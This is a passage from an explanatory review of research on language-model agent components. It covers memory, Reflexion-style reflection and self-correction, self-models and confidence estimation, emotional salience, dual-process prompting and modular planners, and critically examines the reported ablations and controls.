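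Of the parts of episodic memory, access to past records has the strongest support. Organising those records comes second, and matters most when the history is long, many records look alike, or facts change over time. Lessons are a useful addition, especially for finding the right records, but the evidence is against letting a model repeatedly rewrite them and discard the original records. The train agent can keep its note that the user prefers direct trains, as long as the note links to the three bookings behind it and the agent can still find out about the pram.

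## Does reflection help beyond a second attempt?

The lessons in the previous section came from many past tasks. An agent can also write a lesson about a single failure and use it right away in another attempt at the same task, which developers call reflection. An agent that reflects and retries usually beats one that tries only once, but that comparison doesn't show whether reflection helped, because the extra attempt alone could explain the improvement.

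It matters how the agent learns that it failed. It may get outside feedback, such as a failed software test, a game score or a booking site's rejection of a date. Without outside feedback, the model has to judge its own work. The train agent, for example, might reread its order and decide, correctly or not, that it picked the wrong Friday.

### The Reflexion loop

The best-known design comes from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. It works like this:

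1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, a further call receives the record of the attempt and its score, and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The scaffold saves the lesson in a memory that usually holds one to three of them.
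5. The task starts again from the beginning, with the saved lessons in the actor's prompt.

Shinn and colleagues call the store of lessons an episodic memory, although it holds no records of events.

In the household game ALFWorld, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, about 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflection. The evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent without reflection also got a new attempt whenever the rule applied, but it stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

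Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. One version of the agent saw the transcript of its last attempt before retrying, and another also wrote a reflection. The reflection added 8 points. The transcript-only version is a better control than a single attempt, because both versions could see what had already failed. But the gain was only eight questions, and the reflecting agent made an extra model call for each retry. Surprisingly, plain retries fixed none of the failed questions.

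### Correction without feedback

The HotpotQA evaluator knew the correct answers, which a working agent wouldn't. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much depended on that. In one condition, the scaffold checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to change it. These are the accuracies after up to two rounds of revision:

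| Model | Test | First answer | Stops when correct | Model judges itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

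Self-review lowered the score in every row. The models couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and on the mathematics test GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Checking each answer against the correct one prevents this, because the model then revises only wrong answers.

Some of the gain in the fourth column requires no reflection. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program that guessed among the options not yet ruled out would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors in two more tries. That would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

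Huang and colleagues found two more ways to overstate the benefit of self-correction. One is to ignore how many responses it uses. When several copies of a model debated their answers to the mathematics questions, they scored 83.0% using nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. The other is to leave instructions out of the first prompt and supply them in the request for feedback. Earlier researchers had reported a large gain from self-correction on a writing task, but with a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without correction and 75.1 with it.

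### Possible causes of a gain

If an agent does better after reflecting, at least four things could be responsible. Each needs its own control:

| Possible cause | Matched control |
|---|---|
| Another attempt | Retry after the same first failure, carrying nothing over |
| Knowing that the first attempt failed | Retry with one added line saying that the last answer was wrong |
| More computation | Spend the same calls and tokens on something else, such as extra attempts and a vote |
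| The content of the reflection | Replace it with a reflection of equal length about another problem |

To test whether reflection helps, the agent that reflects and the agent that only retries should continue from the same failed first attempt, because otherwise one may have had a luckier start. Both should also get the same outside signal about whether an attempt succeeded, since knowing when to stop helps an agent regardless of what it writes between attempts.

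### Retrying without reflection

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) was an early test of the first control. A program that reliably checks solutions gave a model one of three kinds of feedback, which were that its answer was wrong, what the first error was, or what all the errors were. More detailed feedback lowered performance in two of the three kinds of problem. Repeating the original question until the checker accepted an answer improved performance about as much as feedback did. Potamitis (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, likewise found that retrying without written feedback often beat more elaborate reasoning methods.

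*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with newer models. Each agent had up to six attempts at a task and stopped when it succeeded. The reflecting and non-reflecting agents shared a first attempt. After that, the reflecting agent carried its reflections forward, while the other started afresh. The tasks were 640 short exercises in using web pages (MiniWoB) and 100 purchases in WebShop, a simulated shop.

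| Model | Web pages, retry | Web pages, Reflexion | Shop, retry | Shop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflection helped two of the models and slightly hurt the third. The largest gain, 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano in the shop, has a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gain could still come from extra computation, because Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not tokens or model calls. All three models are lightweight, and stronger ones may behave differently.

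Bai and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on the two tests from the original Reflexion experiments. The agent wrote a reflection after every failure, but the scaffold randomly hid the reflections from some later attempts. On HotpotQA, retries without reflections raised accuracy from 36% to 50% over five attempts. They fixed 14 questions, whereas such retries had fixed none in the 2023 experiments. Retries that always included reflections reached 49%. In ALFWorld, the agent solved 74.6% of tasks without reflections, 76.1% when it always saw them and 81.3% when the scaffold hid them a quarter of the time. With 134 tasks, chance could explain the differences between these final scores.

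Reflection changed the agent's behaviour, even though the totals were similar. In ALFWorld, the reflecting agent solved 15 tasks that the non-reflecting agent missed, and missed 13 that the other solved. Without reflections in the prompt, about 38% of later attempts exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions, compared with 11% with reflections. None of the exact repeats succeeded, so avoiding them is useful, but most of the changed attempts failed as well. A reflection can help an agent avoid repeating a mistake but leave it relying on a wrong explanation of that mistake. In one shop task, the reflecting agent failed all six times, while the other found a different product on its second try.

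Bai and colleagues' own method is designed to avoid this. After each failure, the model lists several possible strategies and divides the remaining attempts among them. The method beat plain retries in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 17 points, although both results for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. It also uses more computation than a plain retry.

### Irrelevant and shuffled reflections

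The most complete set of content controls comes from a training experiment, *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). A model attempted a problem, wrote a reflection of two to five points, and then made a fresh attempt without the reflection. With the reflection back in its prompt, the model rated every token of the fresh attempt, and training raised the probability of the tokens it rated highly. The trained model answers without writing a reflection.

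Liu and colleagues repeated the training with altered reflections. They tested the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and on WebShop:

| Reflection used in training | Mathematics | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 54.2% |
| From a different problem, similar length | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Its own, with the words shuffled | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own, with the sentences reordered | 66.8% | 56.1% |
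| Only whether the attempt was correct | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| The same general advice every time | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Its own, unaltered | 73.3% | 64.7% |

Extra text as long as a reflection added almost nothing, and knowing the outcome added only a little. Most of the gain required a reflection about the specific problem. This is good evidence that a reflection's content can matter. In İşcan's earlier test, by contrast, a placebo prompt did about as well as information about the errors.

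The useful content may have been a solution rather than a diagnosis of an error. The sample reflection that Liu and colleagues print for a geometry problem works out the area of the triangle and gives the answer. The result for reordered sentences is puzzling, because reordering a few bullet points removes no information, yet it eliminated most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning has to be coherent. Because they used reflections only to train the model, the table doesn't show how the same controls would affect a live agent between two attempts.

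A live agent has an additional problem because the record of a failure normally includes the failed action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. As a placebo, the prompt instead reported the failure of a different call, with its own genuine error message. The original call became nearly a million times less likely (a drop of 13.7 natural-log units), which accounts for most of the effect. Most of the problem therefore seems to be copying. Having the failed call in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it again, even though an error message follows it.

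### Repeated mistakes in an open-ended task

Most of the tests so far have a definite answer or goal. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a task with many acceptable answers and a few strict rules. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have an obvious wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

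In each of 64 sessions, a model had to produce four questions. It invented them in half of the sessions and looked for existing trick questions that weren't already part of the test in the other half. Three language models judged each question, and a single objection was enough to fail it. The model then wrote about each failure in three ways, as an explanation, a set of keywords and a list of instructions, and made a new attempt with each. In a fourth attempt, it simply replaced the failed question.

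The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%. It couldn't have fallen, because Weatherhead and colleagues kept every question that had passed and replaced only the failures. A better comparison is with a second try of the same quality as the first. If p is the first pass rate and the attempts are independent, two tries should give 1 − (1 − p)²:

| Task | First attempt | After a second attempt | Expected from two equal tries |
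|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |

By this rough estimate, reflection helped when the models could search for questions but not when they had to invent them. The estimate somewhat understates the benefit of reflection, because the questions that needed a second attempt came disproportionately from the weaker models and harder prompts. The plain replacements, which are a more direct control, did about as well as the attempts with keywords or instructions. Written explanations did better overall, but in six of the eight models individually, the advantage could have been due to chance.

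Weatherhead and colleagues also checked whether the models repeated the same kind of mistake, such as copying a known question. A model that can use its own criticism should at least avoid the fault it has just described. Of roughly 788 second attempts, 567 failed again, and 85.36% of those failed for the same type of reason as the original. This means about 61% of all second attempts repeated the original type of failure.

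Most of the 85% would be expected by chance, because a few types of failure were very common. When Weatherhead and colleagues randomly reassigned the observed failures within each task and type of reflection, 74.69% still matched the original type. The models repeated a type of failure about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. The odds of repetition were about half as high when the models searched for existing questions as when they invented questions.

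In one session, o4-mini proposed a famous riddle about lily pads spreading over a lake. In its reasoning, it mentioned the rule against using questions from the test but wrongly concluded that this one was allowed. On its second attempt, it defended the riddle and submitted it again. Models trained for extended reasoning and the other models both gained about 22 points on average. All eight models are now old, and the judges agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact rates are less reliable than the comparison with chance.

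### Training a model to reflect

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, tried to train models directly to write better reflections, a skill that a scaffold can prompt for but not teach. When a model failed a task, it wrote a reflection and tried again. If the second attempt succeeded, the training rewarded only the tokens of the reflection, not those of the answer. This was meant to teach the model how to reflect in general, without teaching it the task.

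Bensal and colleagues used two tasks with automatic checks. One was choosing the right software function and filling in its parameters. The other, Countdown, was combining a few numbers to reach a target. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, functions | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
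| Llama 3.1 8B, functions | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement appears on the first try, before the model has reflected on anything. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflection improved the models' reasoning in general. The models may also have learned the tasks themselves, since a reflection that contained the right equation would have earned the reward just as useful advice would.

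It is also hard to tell how much the reflections improved. Before training, the smallest Qwen model corrected about 4% of its failed Countdown answers on the second try, and after training it corrected about 16%. But training also raised its first-try accuracy from 6% to 35%, so it should do better on a plain retry too. Bensal and colleagues report no retries without reflection, so their results can't separate the effect of better reflections from the effect of the model getting better at the task.

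Other methods train models to correct their answers. SCoRe rewards a model for improving its answer over two turns, and RISE trains it on records of repeated improvement. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, SCoRe scored 70.2% on the competition problems and RISE scored 69.8%, against 68.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both gains amount to less than one problem in 30.

The main change that training has brought since 2023 is that models get outside feedback earlier. During training, an automatic checker marks which attempts succeeded, and the trained model can then do better without a checker. Current reasoning models also reconsider their steps within a single call, before answering. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that this ability already develops in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and doesn't come only from later reinforcement learning.

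Such models may already reflect more than they need to. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduces reflection by changing a model's internal activity as it reasons. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 43% with little loss of accuracy, and unnecessary reflection was most common in stronger models. When a model already reflects this much, a separate reflection module has less to add. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026), for example, a reflection step with a fixed number of retries substantially changed how the agents worked but improved their output only modestly.

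## What do self-models, emotions and brain-inspired modules add?

A self-model is a lasting description of the agent, unlike a reflection, which concerns one attempt. An example is the note in the train agent's prompt that it has entered dates wrongly before. The agent can use a self-model to decide when to check its work, ask for help or stop. Other developers add emotions, separate steps for intuitive and deliberate thinking, or modules named after brain functions. Many of these additions raised a score on some test, but the gain often came from something simpler, such as a hint, an importance score or a rule check.

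### Monitoring and control

Metacognition consists of monitoring, which means judging how well one's own thinking is going, and control, which means acting on that judgement. The train agent is monitoring when it estimates how likely it is to have picked the right Friday, and exercising control when it asks the user because that estimate is low. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often use the word for any step in which a model reviews and revises its output, which matches the psychological concept only loosely.

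An agent can estimate its own reliability by having its scaffold ask the model how sure it is, draw several answers and count how many agree, or train a small predictor on past successes and failures. The estimate can be good in two different senses. It is *calibrated* if the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, and *sensitive* if confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

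The usual measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

Suppose the train agent makes three correct bookings with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each correct booking with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct booking has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. An agent that is correct 88% of the time and always reports 88% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives correct and wrong answers the same confidence.

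### A self-model removed from a small network

One of the most dramatic ablations of a self-model was done on small neural networks rather than a language model. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained these networks to move around a simulated grid by imitating a program that gave the right action at every step. Each network receives a seven-by-seven patch of squares as input, carries information forward in a recurrent network of 64 units, and writes to a workspace with four slots. The self-model compresses the workspace, the recurrent state and the intended action into a short summary.

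In the main test, the agent saw a blurred cue and walked to one of two zones to identify it. On half of the trials, it also gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the agent was right and lost one if it was wrong. Phua then repeated the test with the self-model's output replaced by zeros. Across 20 separately trained networks, accuracy went from 88.5% to 88.2%, but the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50.

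Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they can't see. The result also fits higher-order theories of consciousness, which hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state.

However, both halves of the result follow from the wiring. The part of the network that chose the action took its input directly from the workspace, so removing the self-model could hardly affect it. The part that reported confidence received input only from the self-model. Once that input was all zeros, confidence stayed at about 0.54 on every trial, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Phua chose this wiring to make the two abilities separable. The experiment shows that an engineer can build them separately, but not that an agent needs a self-model to judge its own answers.

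To test that, Phua would have had to train the confidence output to read the workspace directly. One control comes close, replacing the self-model's summary with one from principal component analysis, a standard statistical compression method. The self-model predicted errors better than this replacement by about five points of AUROC. That is probably a fairer estimate of its contribution than the 42 points lost when the confidence output had no information. In one network, the self-model failed to learn, and a simple linear predictor that read the workspace did better.

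The same problem affects Phua's test of global workspace theory. The agents had to remember two cues and report them later. They succeeded in 99.5% of episodes with all four workspace slots, 28.1% with two and none without a workspace. But Phua had routed the cues only through the workspace, so an agent without it never received them.

A third experiment is more informative because it also tested agents with their self-model switched off. Phua added random noise to the workspace, where the normal signal has a standard deviation of 1. In agents with only a workspace, accuracy fell to 75% when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.04. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even at 0.50. They were just as robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the action output read the workspace directly, so the self-model wasn't protecting them by filtering noise. Something else about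 how these agents were built or trained must have made them robust.

None of these numbers carries over to language model agents. A scaffold doesn't usually control every route a language model could use to judge its own answer. If a developer deleted the train agent's self-description, the base model could still express more doubt about some bookings than others, so the agent's AUROC needn't fall to 0.5. How well it would do is unclear. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites some studies that find behaviour resembling metacognition in language models and others that find their confidence judgements far from effective. Phua also trained the confidence output on labelled successes and failures, whereas a scaffold doesn't change the base model's weights.

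### Mosaic-Agent and the answerer's hints

Mosaic-Agent contains a language model and a module called metacognition. It plays Turtle Soup, a game in which one player describes a strange situation and another asks yes-or-no questions to uncover the story behind it. In *What to Ask Next?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one copy of a model ask up to 30 questions and another copy, which knew the full story, answer them. Experts had listed a few key clues for each story. When a question touched on one, the answerer marked its reply, and the scaffold saved the exchange in a separate list.

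The agent had three other modules. *Deliberation* rewrote a summary of the story so far every five turns and listed what was still doubtful. *Metacognition* decided which genre the story belonged to and selected a questioning strategy for it. *Pruning* chose the best of three candidate questions. Zhou and colleagues removed these parts from an agent built on DeepSeek-R1 and scored its final account of each story out of 100:

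| Version of the agent | Overall score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.14 | – |
| Without deliberation | 51.76 | 5.38 |
| Without metacognition | 51.07 | 6.07 |
| Without pruning | 49.80 | 7.34 |
| Without key clues | 46.73 | 10.41 |
| "Without all agents" | 46.24 | 10.90 |

Removing the key clues took away both a list of notes and the answerer's signals about which questions were on the right track. Much of the ten-point loss may therefore come from losing the help of a player who knows the solution. A train-booking agent would rarely have such help.

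Zhou and colleagues conclude that the other modules are ineffective without the clues, because an agent with all three modules but no clues scored about the same as the agent in the last row. This conclusion holds only if the agent in the last row also had no clues, which the label doesn't make clear. If it had none, the three modules together added only half a point without clues, and the experiment lacks the most useful comparison, an agent with only the clue list. If it did have the clues, they helped little without the modules, and the psychological modules deserve more credit. A factorial experiment would have shown how much the clues and the modules contribute separately and together.

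The metacognition module has a misleading name in any case. It monitors the puzzle, not the agent's own thinking. It takes three votes on the genre and combines their confidence v with its previous confidence c:

new confidence = 0.7c + 0.3v

The agent changes strategy only if the new value exceeds the old one by more than 0.1, which means v must exceed c by more than 1/3. Once the module's confidence is above 2/3, even a unanimous vote for a different genre can't change the strategy until that confidence falls. This prevents the agent from switching back and forth, but it can also keep the agent committed to a wrong guess.

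The metacognition module could more plainly be called "genre-specific advice", since human experts helped to design its strategies. Removing the module also removed their advice. Giving the agent the strategy for a randomly chosen genre would show whether the classification matters or whether any expert advice helps. Removing metacognition lowered the score for the agent's conclusion from 59.45 to 47.70 but slightly raised its score for logic, from 54.72 to 56.14, a difference that the overall score doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues ran each puzzle only once, so the ranking of the three modules, which differ by about two points, could easily change in a second run.

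### Learning when to stop thinking

A self-model could also help an agent decide how long to work on a problem. In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) tested this with networks of 4 to 6 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Each network had to work out the final order of five objects after a series of rearrangements. It updated its internal state in a loop and produced a probability of stopping after each step, a method known as learned halting.

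Every problem carried a stake of 1 or 8, and the payoff was the share of the total stakes that the network earned with correct answers. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues compared four ways of distributing roughly the same average number of steps:

| How the steps were distributed | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The same number for every problem | 0.467 |
| According to difficulty | 0.546 |
| According to a calculation that included the stakes | 0.698 |
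| Learned halting | 0.921 |

Learned halting's 0.223 advantage over the best plan made in advance may not come entirely from the network monitoring its own progress, because the methods also differed in how the answer was read out. Learned halting passed the output layer a weighted mixture of the states from all the steps. The output layer had been trained to decode only such mixtures, but the other three methods gave it a single state.

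Arrabal-Campos and colleagues recorded the network's states and read them out in different ways to separate the two effects. In this analysis, learned halting beat an even distribution of steps by 0.430, of which 0.383 came from the readout and 0.047 from stopping at different points on different problems.

They then kept the mixture readout for every method and gave each problem the stopping probabilities the network had produced for another problem, the same kind of control as Chen and Chen's shuffled predictions. The swap left the average number of steps unchanged and moved the stopping point of a typical problem by 1.44 steps, but it lowered the payoff by only 0.0011 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0019). The network had learned a good general pattern of stopping, but tailoring the stopping point to each problem added almost nothing to the payoff.

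A different self-model in the same experiments did help. The calculation in the third row of the table chose the number of steps n that gave the largest value of:

stake × P(success after n steps) − λn

Here λ is the penalty for each step, and the probability is an estimate of the network's chance of success, learned from its earlier results. Taking the stakes into account gained 0.151 over using difficulty alone. Replacing the learned estimate with a hand-written rule lost about 0.06 of the payoff. This self-model monitors the network's ability, and its estimate controls the network's effort, so it performs both halves of metacognition. The task was unusually clean, though, because the program had the exact value of every stake and the stakes were unrelated to the content of the problems.

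When Arrabal-Campos and colleagues connected the stakes to the halting mechanism and trained the whole network, it used no more steps on valuable problems than on others. In these experiments, the decision to use more steps on valuable problems had to be written in code.

They also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, without changing its weights. A common way to estimate such a model's reliability is to draw several answers and check whether they agree. In the main test, the most common of sixteen answers was wrong about 83% of the time, since the model tended to repeat the same mistake. Drawing more answers until they agreed raised the payoff by at most 0.017 over a plan made in advance. An agent that treats agreement as knowledge can therefore be confidently wrong, though this is only one model, from 2024, and agreement may be more or less informative in others.

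With the language model, planning by stakes helped more when the amount of work a problem required couldn't be known in advance. It raised the payoff by 0.131 on a task where the model had to follow links around a loop until it reached a target, compared with 0.019 on arithmetic problems, where the work was easier to predict.

### Emotional salience in memory

Emotion can direct attention to something that a search for similar text would miss. If a user once missed a funeral because of a cancelled train, that event matters to any later trip with a tight deadline, even if the new request mentions neither funerals nor cancellations. The agent in *PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad et al., 2026) stores each significant event twice, once as a fact and once as an emotional memory with a salience between 0 and 1.

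When the agent responds, the scaffold retrieves the ten most similar facts. For emotional memories, it finds the 30 most similar, then keeps the ten with the highest salience. The agent also has a changing emotional state, a record of its relationships and a nightly step that recombines recent memories into a kind of dream. Amanlou and colleagues tested only the salience ranking in a controlled experiment.

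They wrote three scenarios about a family quarrel, a dismissive manager and a friend's betrayal. Each included 36 emotional memories, and they marked ten of these in advance as critical to the conflict. All versions of the agent received 20 memories in total:

| Version | Critical memories found | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two stores, ranked by salience | 93.3% | 0.718 |
| Two stores, ranked by similarity | 50.0% | 0.729 |
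| One store, ranked by similarity | 66.7% | 0.734 |

The first two rows differ only in the ranking rule, so the comparison is well matched, but the result is close to circular. In the family scenario, the ten critical memories are also the ten with the highest salience, from 0.82 to 0.98, while no other memory exceeds 0.78. The similarity search excludes only six of the 36 memories, so ranking the rest by salience will find nearly all the critical ones. The experiment confirms that the code sorts correctly, but doesn't show that an agent could work out for itself which memories matter.

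Splitting memory into facts and feelings didn't help on its own either. The agent with two stores and no salience ranking found fewer critical memories than the agent with one store. Three scenarios also provide little statistical evidence. With only one pair per scenario, the standard test Amanlou and colleagues used for pairwise comparisons can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the difference.

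The evidence that a better memory leads to better behaviour is weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 27 responses, and five people rated them without knowing which version had produced each one. The average ratings out of 5 were 4.76 with salience, 4.62 with two plain stores and 4.60 with one. After Amanlou and colleagues adjusted for differences between raters, the overall comparison was not significant (p = 0.12). All the responses were good, possibly because the prompt already described the conflict. Amanlou and colleagues suggest that memory would be more likely to matter if the trigger were hidden several turns back.

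PsychoAgent, by Amanlou and colleagues, records whether each memory is pleasant or unpleasant, but its retrieval rule ignores this and ranks memories only by their salience score. Calling that score "importance" would not change which memories it retrieves. The characters in Smallville already scored memories by importance. PsychoAgent differs in that it filters memories by relevance before ranking them by importance.

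### An emotion that arrives after the plan

The order of steps matters even more in Buscaroli and Tamburini (2026), in *Feeling First, Speaking Second*. Their agent plays a character in a conversation, and its design draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In each turn, the scaffold makes separate calls to a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do the following:

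1. Interpret what the user said and retrieve memories.
2. Update the character's mood, relationships and goals.
3. Plan a response that serves the goals.
4. Write the character's uncensored emotional reaction, which stands for System 1.
5. Combine the plan and the reaction into a reply, which stands for System 2.

Buscaroli and Tamburini tried this with a cynical intellectual in therapy and an innocent worker under police interrogation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the results from 1 to 5. The inner reactions scored 4.78 in both scenarios. The replies, which were supposed to balance emotion and strategy, scored 4.20 in therapy but only 3.50 in the interrogation. The worker's inner monologue was full of terror, but his replies were too calm for his situation.

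The order of the steps is a plausible explanation. The scaffold generated the worker's plan to cooperate before it generated his fear, and the model was then instructed to filter the emotion through the plan, so the fear could not change it. Buscaroli and Tamburini propose putting the emotional reaction first but didn't test that version.

Buscaroli and Tamburini didn't remove any step or compare the agent with a plain prompt, so we can't tell from their scores what the emotion module adds. The two scenarios also used different characters, and the worker may simply have been harder to play. The comparison used only four conversations, with 54 turns in total, and Buscaroli and Tamburini call the bias towards calm reasoning anecdotal.

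The emotional reaction step also leaves out the character's goals, which are central to the appraisal theories it is based on. These theories hold that emotions arise when people evaluate a situation in relation to their goals. Buscaroli and Tamburini omitted the goals to keep the prompt simple and to create a sharper conflict with the plan. Without the goals, "write a blunt first reaction" describes the step at least as well as "appraisal" does.

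Their check on personality is also weak. They gave each character a personality questionnaire and compared the answers with an intended profile by cosine similarity. The intellectual scored 0.91, but a character with the same score on all five traits would have reached 0.87. His agreeableness was 3.11 instead of the intended 1.11.

### Two streams for debugging

Dual-process ideas are easier to evaluate in programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails. *Dual-Process Scaffold Reasoning for Enhancing LLM Code Debugging* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-part prompt that the model completes in a single call. In the scaffold stream, the model ignores the faulty program and writes test cases, a new solution and an explanation of it. In the analytic stream, it looks for the faults in the original. In the integration stream, it compares the two and writes the final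 correction.

Hsieh and colleagues used 1,414 Python problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, these were the main results:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain request to fix the code | 85.56% |
| "Think step by step" | 85.21% |
| Best earlier debugging method | 86.43% |
| All three streams | 88.91% |
| Without the analytic stream | 88.30% |
| Without the scaffold stream | 86.70% |
| Pseudocode instead of a new solution | 86.96% |

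The complete method solved about 47 more problems than the plain request, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The average gain across four models was smaller, at 2.4 percentage points. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since asking the model to think step by step didn't help. However, no condition used a placebo prompt of the same length and structure.

Without the analytic stream, the agent solved only about nine fewer problems, a difference well within the range of chance. Without the scaffold stream, it solved about 31 fewer, and replacing the new solution with pseudocode reduced the total by nearly as many. The most useful ingredient is therefore probably a fresh solution for comparison. The analytic stream may still help with difficult problems and logic errors, where the complete method did better than either stream alone, but the agent did slightly better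 without it on easy and medium problems.

An instruction such as "solve the problem yourself before you look for the bug" might capture most of this benefit. The theory in the title contributes less than it seems to, because Hsieh and colleagues assign both streams to System 2, so their experiment doesn't contrast a fast process with a slow one. "Scaffold" comes from a separate theory about the temporary support that teachers give learners, although here the model must build its own support.

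### The Modular Agentic Planner

The six-module planner from the first section has the strongest performance evidence among the designs here. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) noted that language models often propose impossible moves but can recognise them as impossible when asked separately, so they gave each part of planning its own prompt. The *Actor* proposes moves, and the *Monitor* rejects any that break the rules and explains why. For each remaining move, the *Predictor* describes the resulting state and the *Evaluator* estimates how many more steps would be needed. The other two modules set an intermediate goal and decide when the agent has reached each goal.

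The Predictor and Evaluator let the planner search a tree of possible moves, usually two moves deep. On the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, the planner solved almost seven times as many problems as GPT-4 did when asked directly. With four disks, the other methods solved almost nothing. The planner never proposed an illegal move, even with four disks. It also solved every problem in one of the navigation tasks.

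A single answer from GPT-4 uses far less computation than the planner, so the other baselines are more informative. Several copies of GPT-4 that debated did worse than the planner, which suggests that extra calls aren't enough without specialised roles. An existing tree-search method also did worse. On another set of planning problems, the planner beat that method even without its own tree search. Describing a good strategy for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt helped GPT-4 but didn't close the gap with the planner. Performance fell when Mondal and colleagues removed individual modules from the planner, and they conclude that each one is important.

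These experiments support dividing the work among specialised calls, at least with GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, but they provide much less evidence about the brain. Reinforcement learning also uses separate functions for proposing actions, predicting states and evaluating them, and Mondal and colleagues cite both traditions. The preprint emphasises a "modular agentic architecture", while the journal version is titled *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, but the change in description doesn't affect how well the planner works.

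Removing a module can also hurt the performance of planners that aren't described in brain-inspired terms. *M-Plan* (2026) has modules called Planner, Insighter, Hinter and Optimizer. Removing the Hinter, which supplies hints while the agent plans, severely reduced performance on formal planning problems.

The planner's Monitor shows how much a module can differ from the neuroscience behind it. In conflict-monitoring theory, competition between incompatible responses signals that the brain needs more control. The Monitor checks whether a proposed move is legal, so "rule checker" would be an equally accurate name. For the Tower of Hanoi, a few lines of ordinary code could make this check without a language model.

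A fairer test of the theory would make the planner's search depth depend on conflict between options. The planner could search one move deep when the Actor clearly favours one option, and three moves deep when several look equally good. If this solved more problems than a fixed depth using the same total compute, the idea from neuroscience would have contributed something that a rule checker doesn't.

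## Which components survive when combinations are tested?

Removing Mosaic-Agent's modules one at a time couldn't show how much they helped separately and how much together. Liu answered that question for a simpler agent by testing all 32 combinations of five common components. Tools were the only component that clearly helped on both kinds of task, and a planning instruction usually made the agent worse. However, all five components were short instructions, and memory can make a large difference in longer tasks, where it is a working store.

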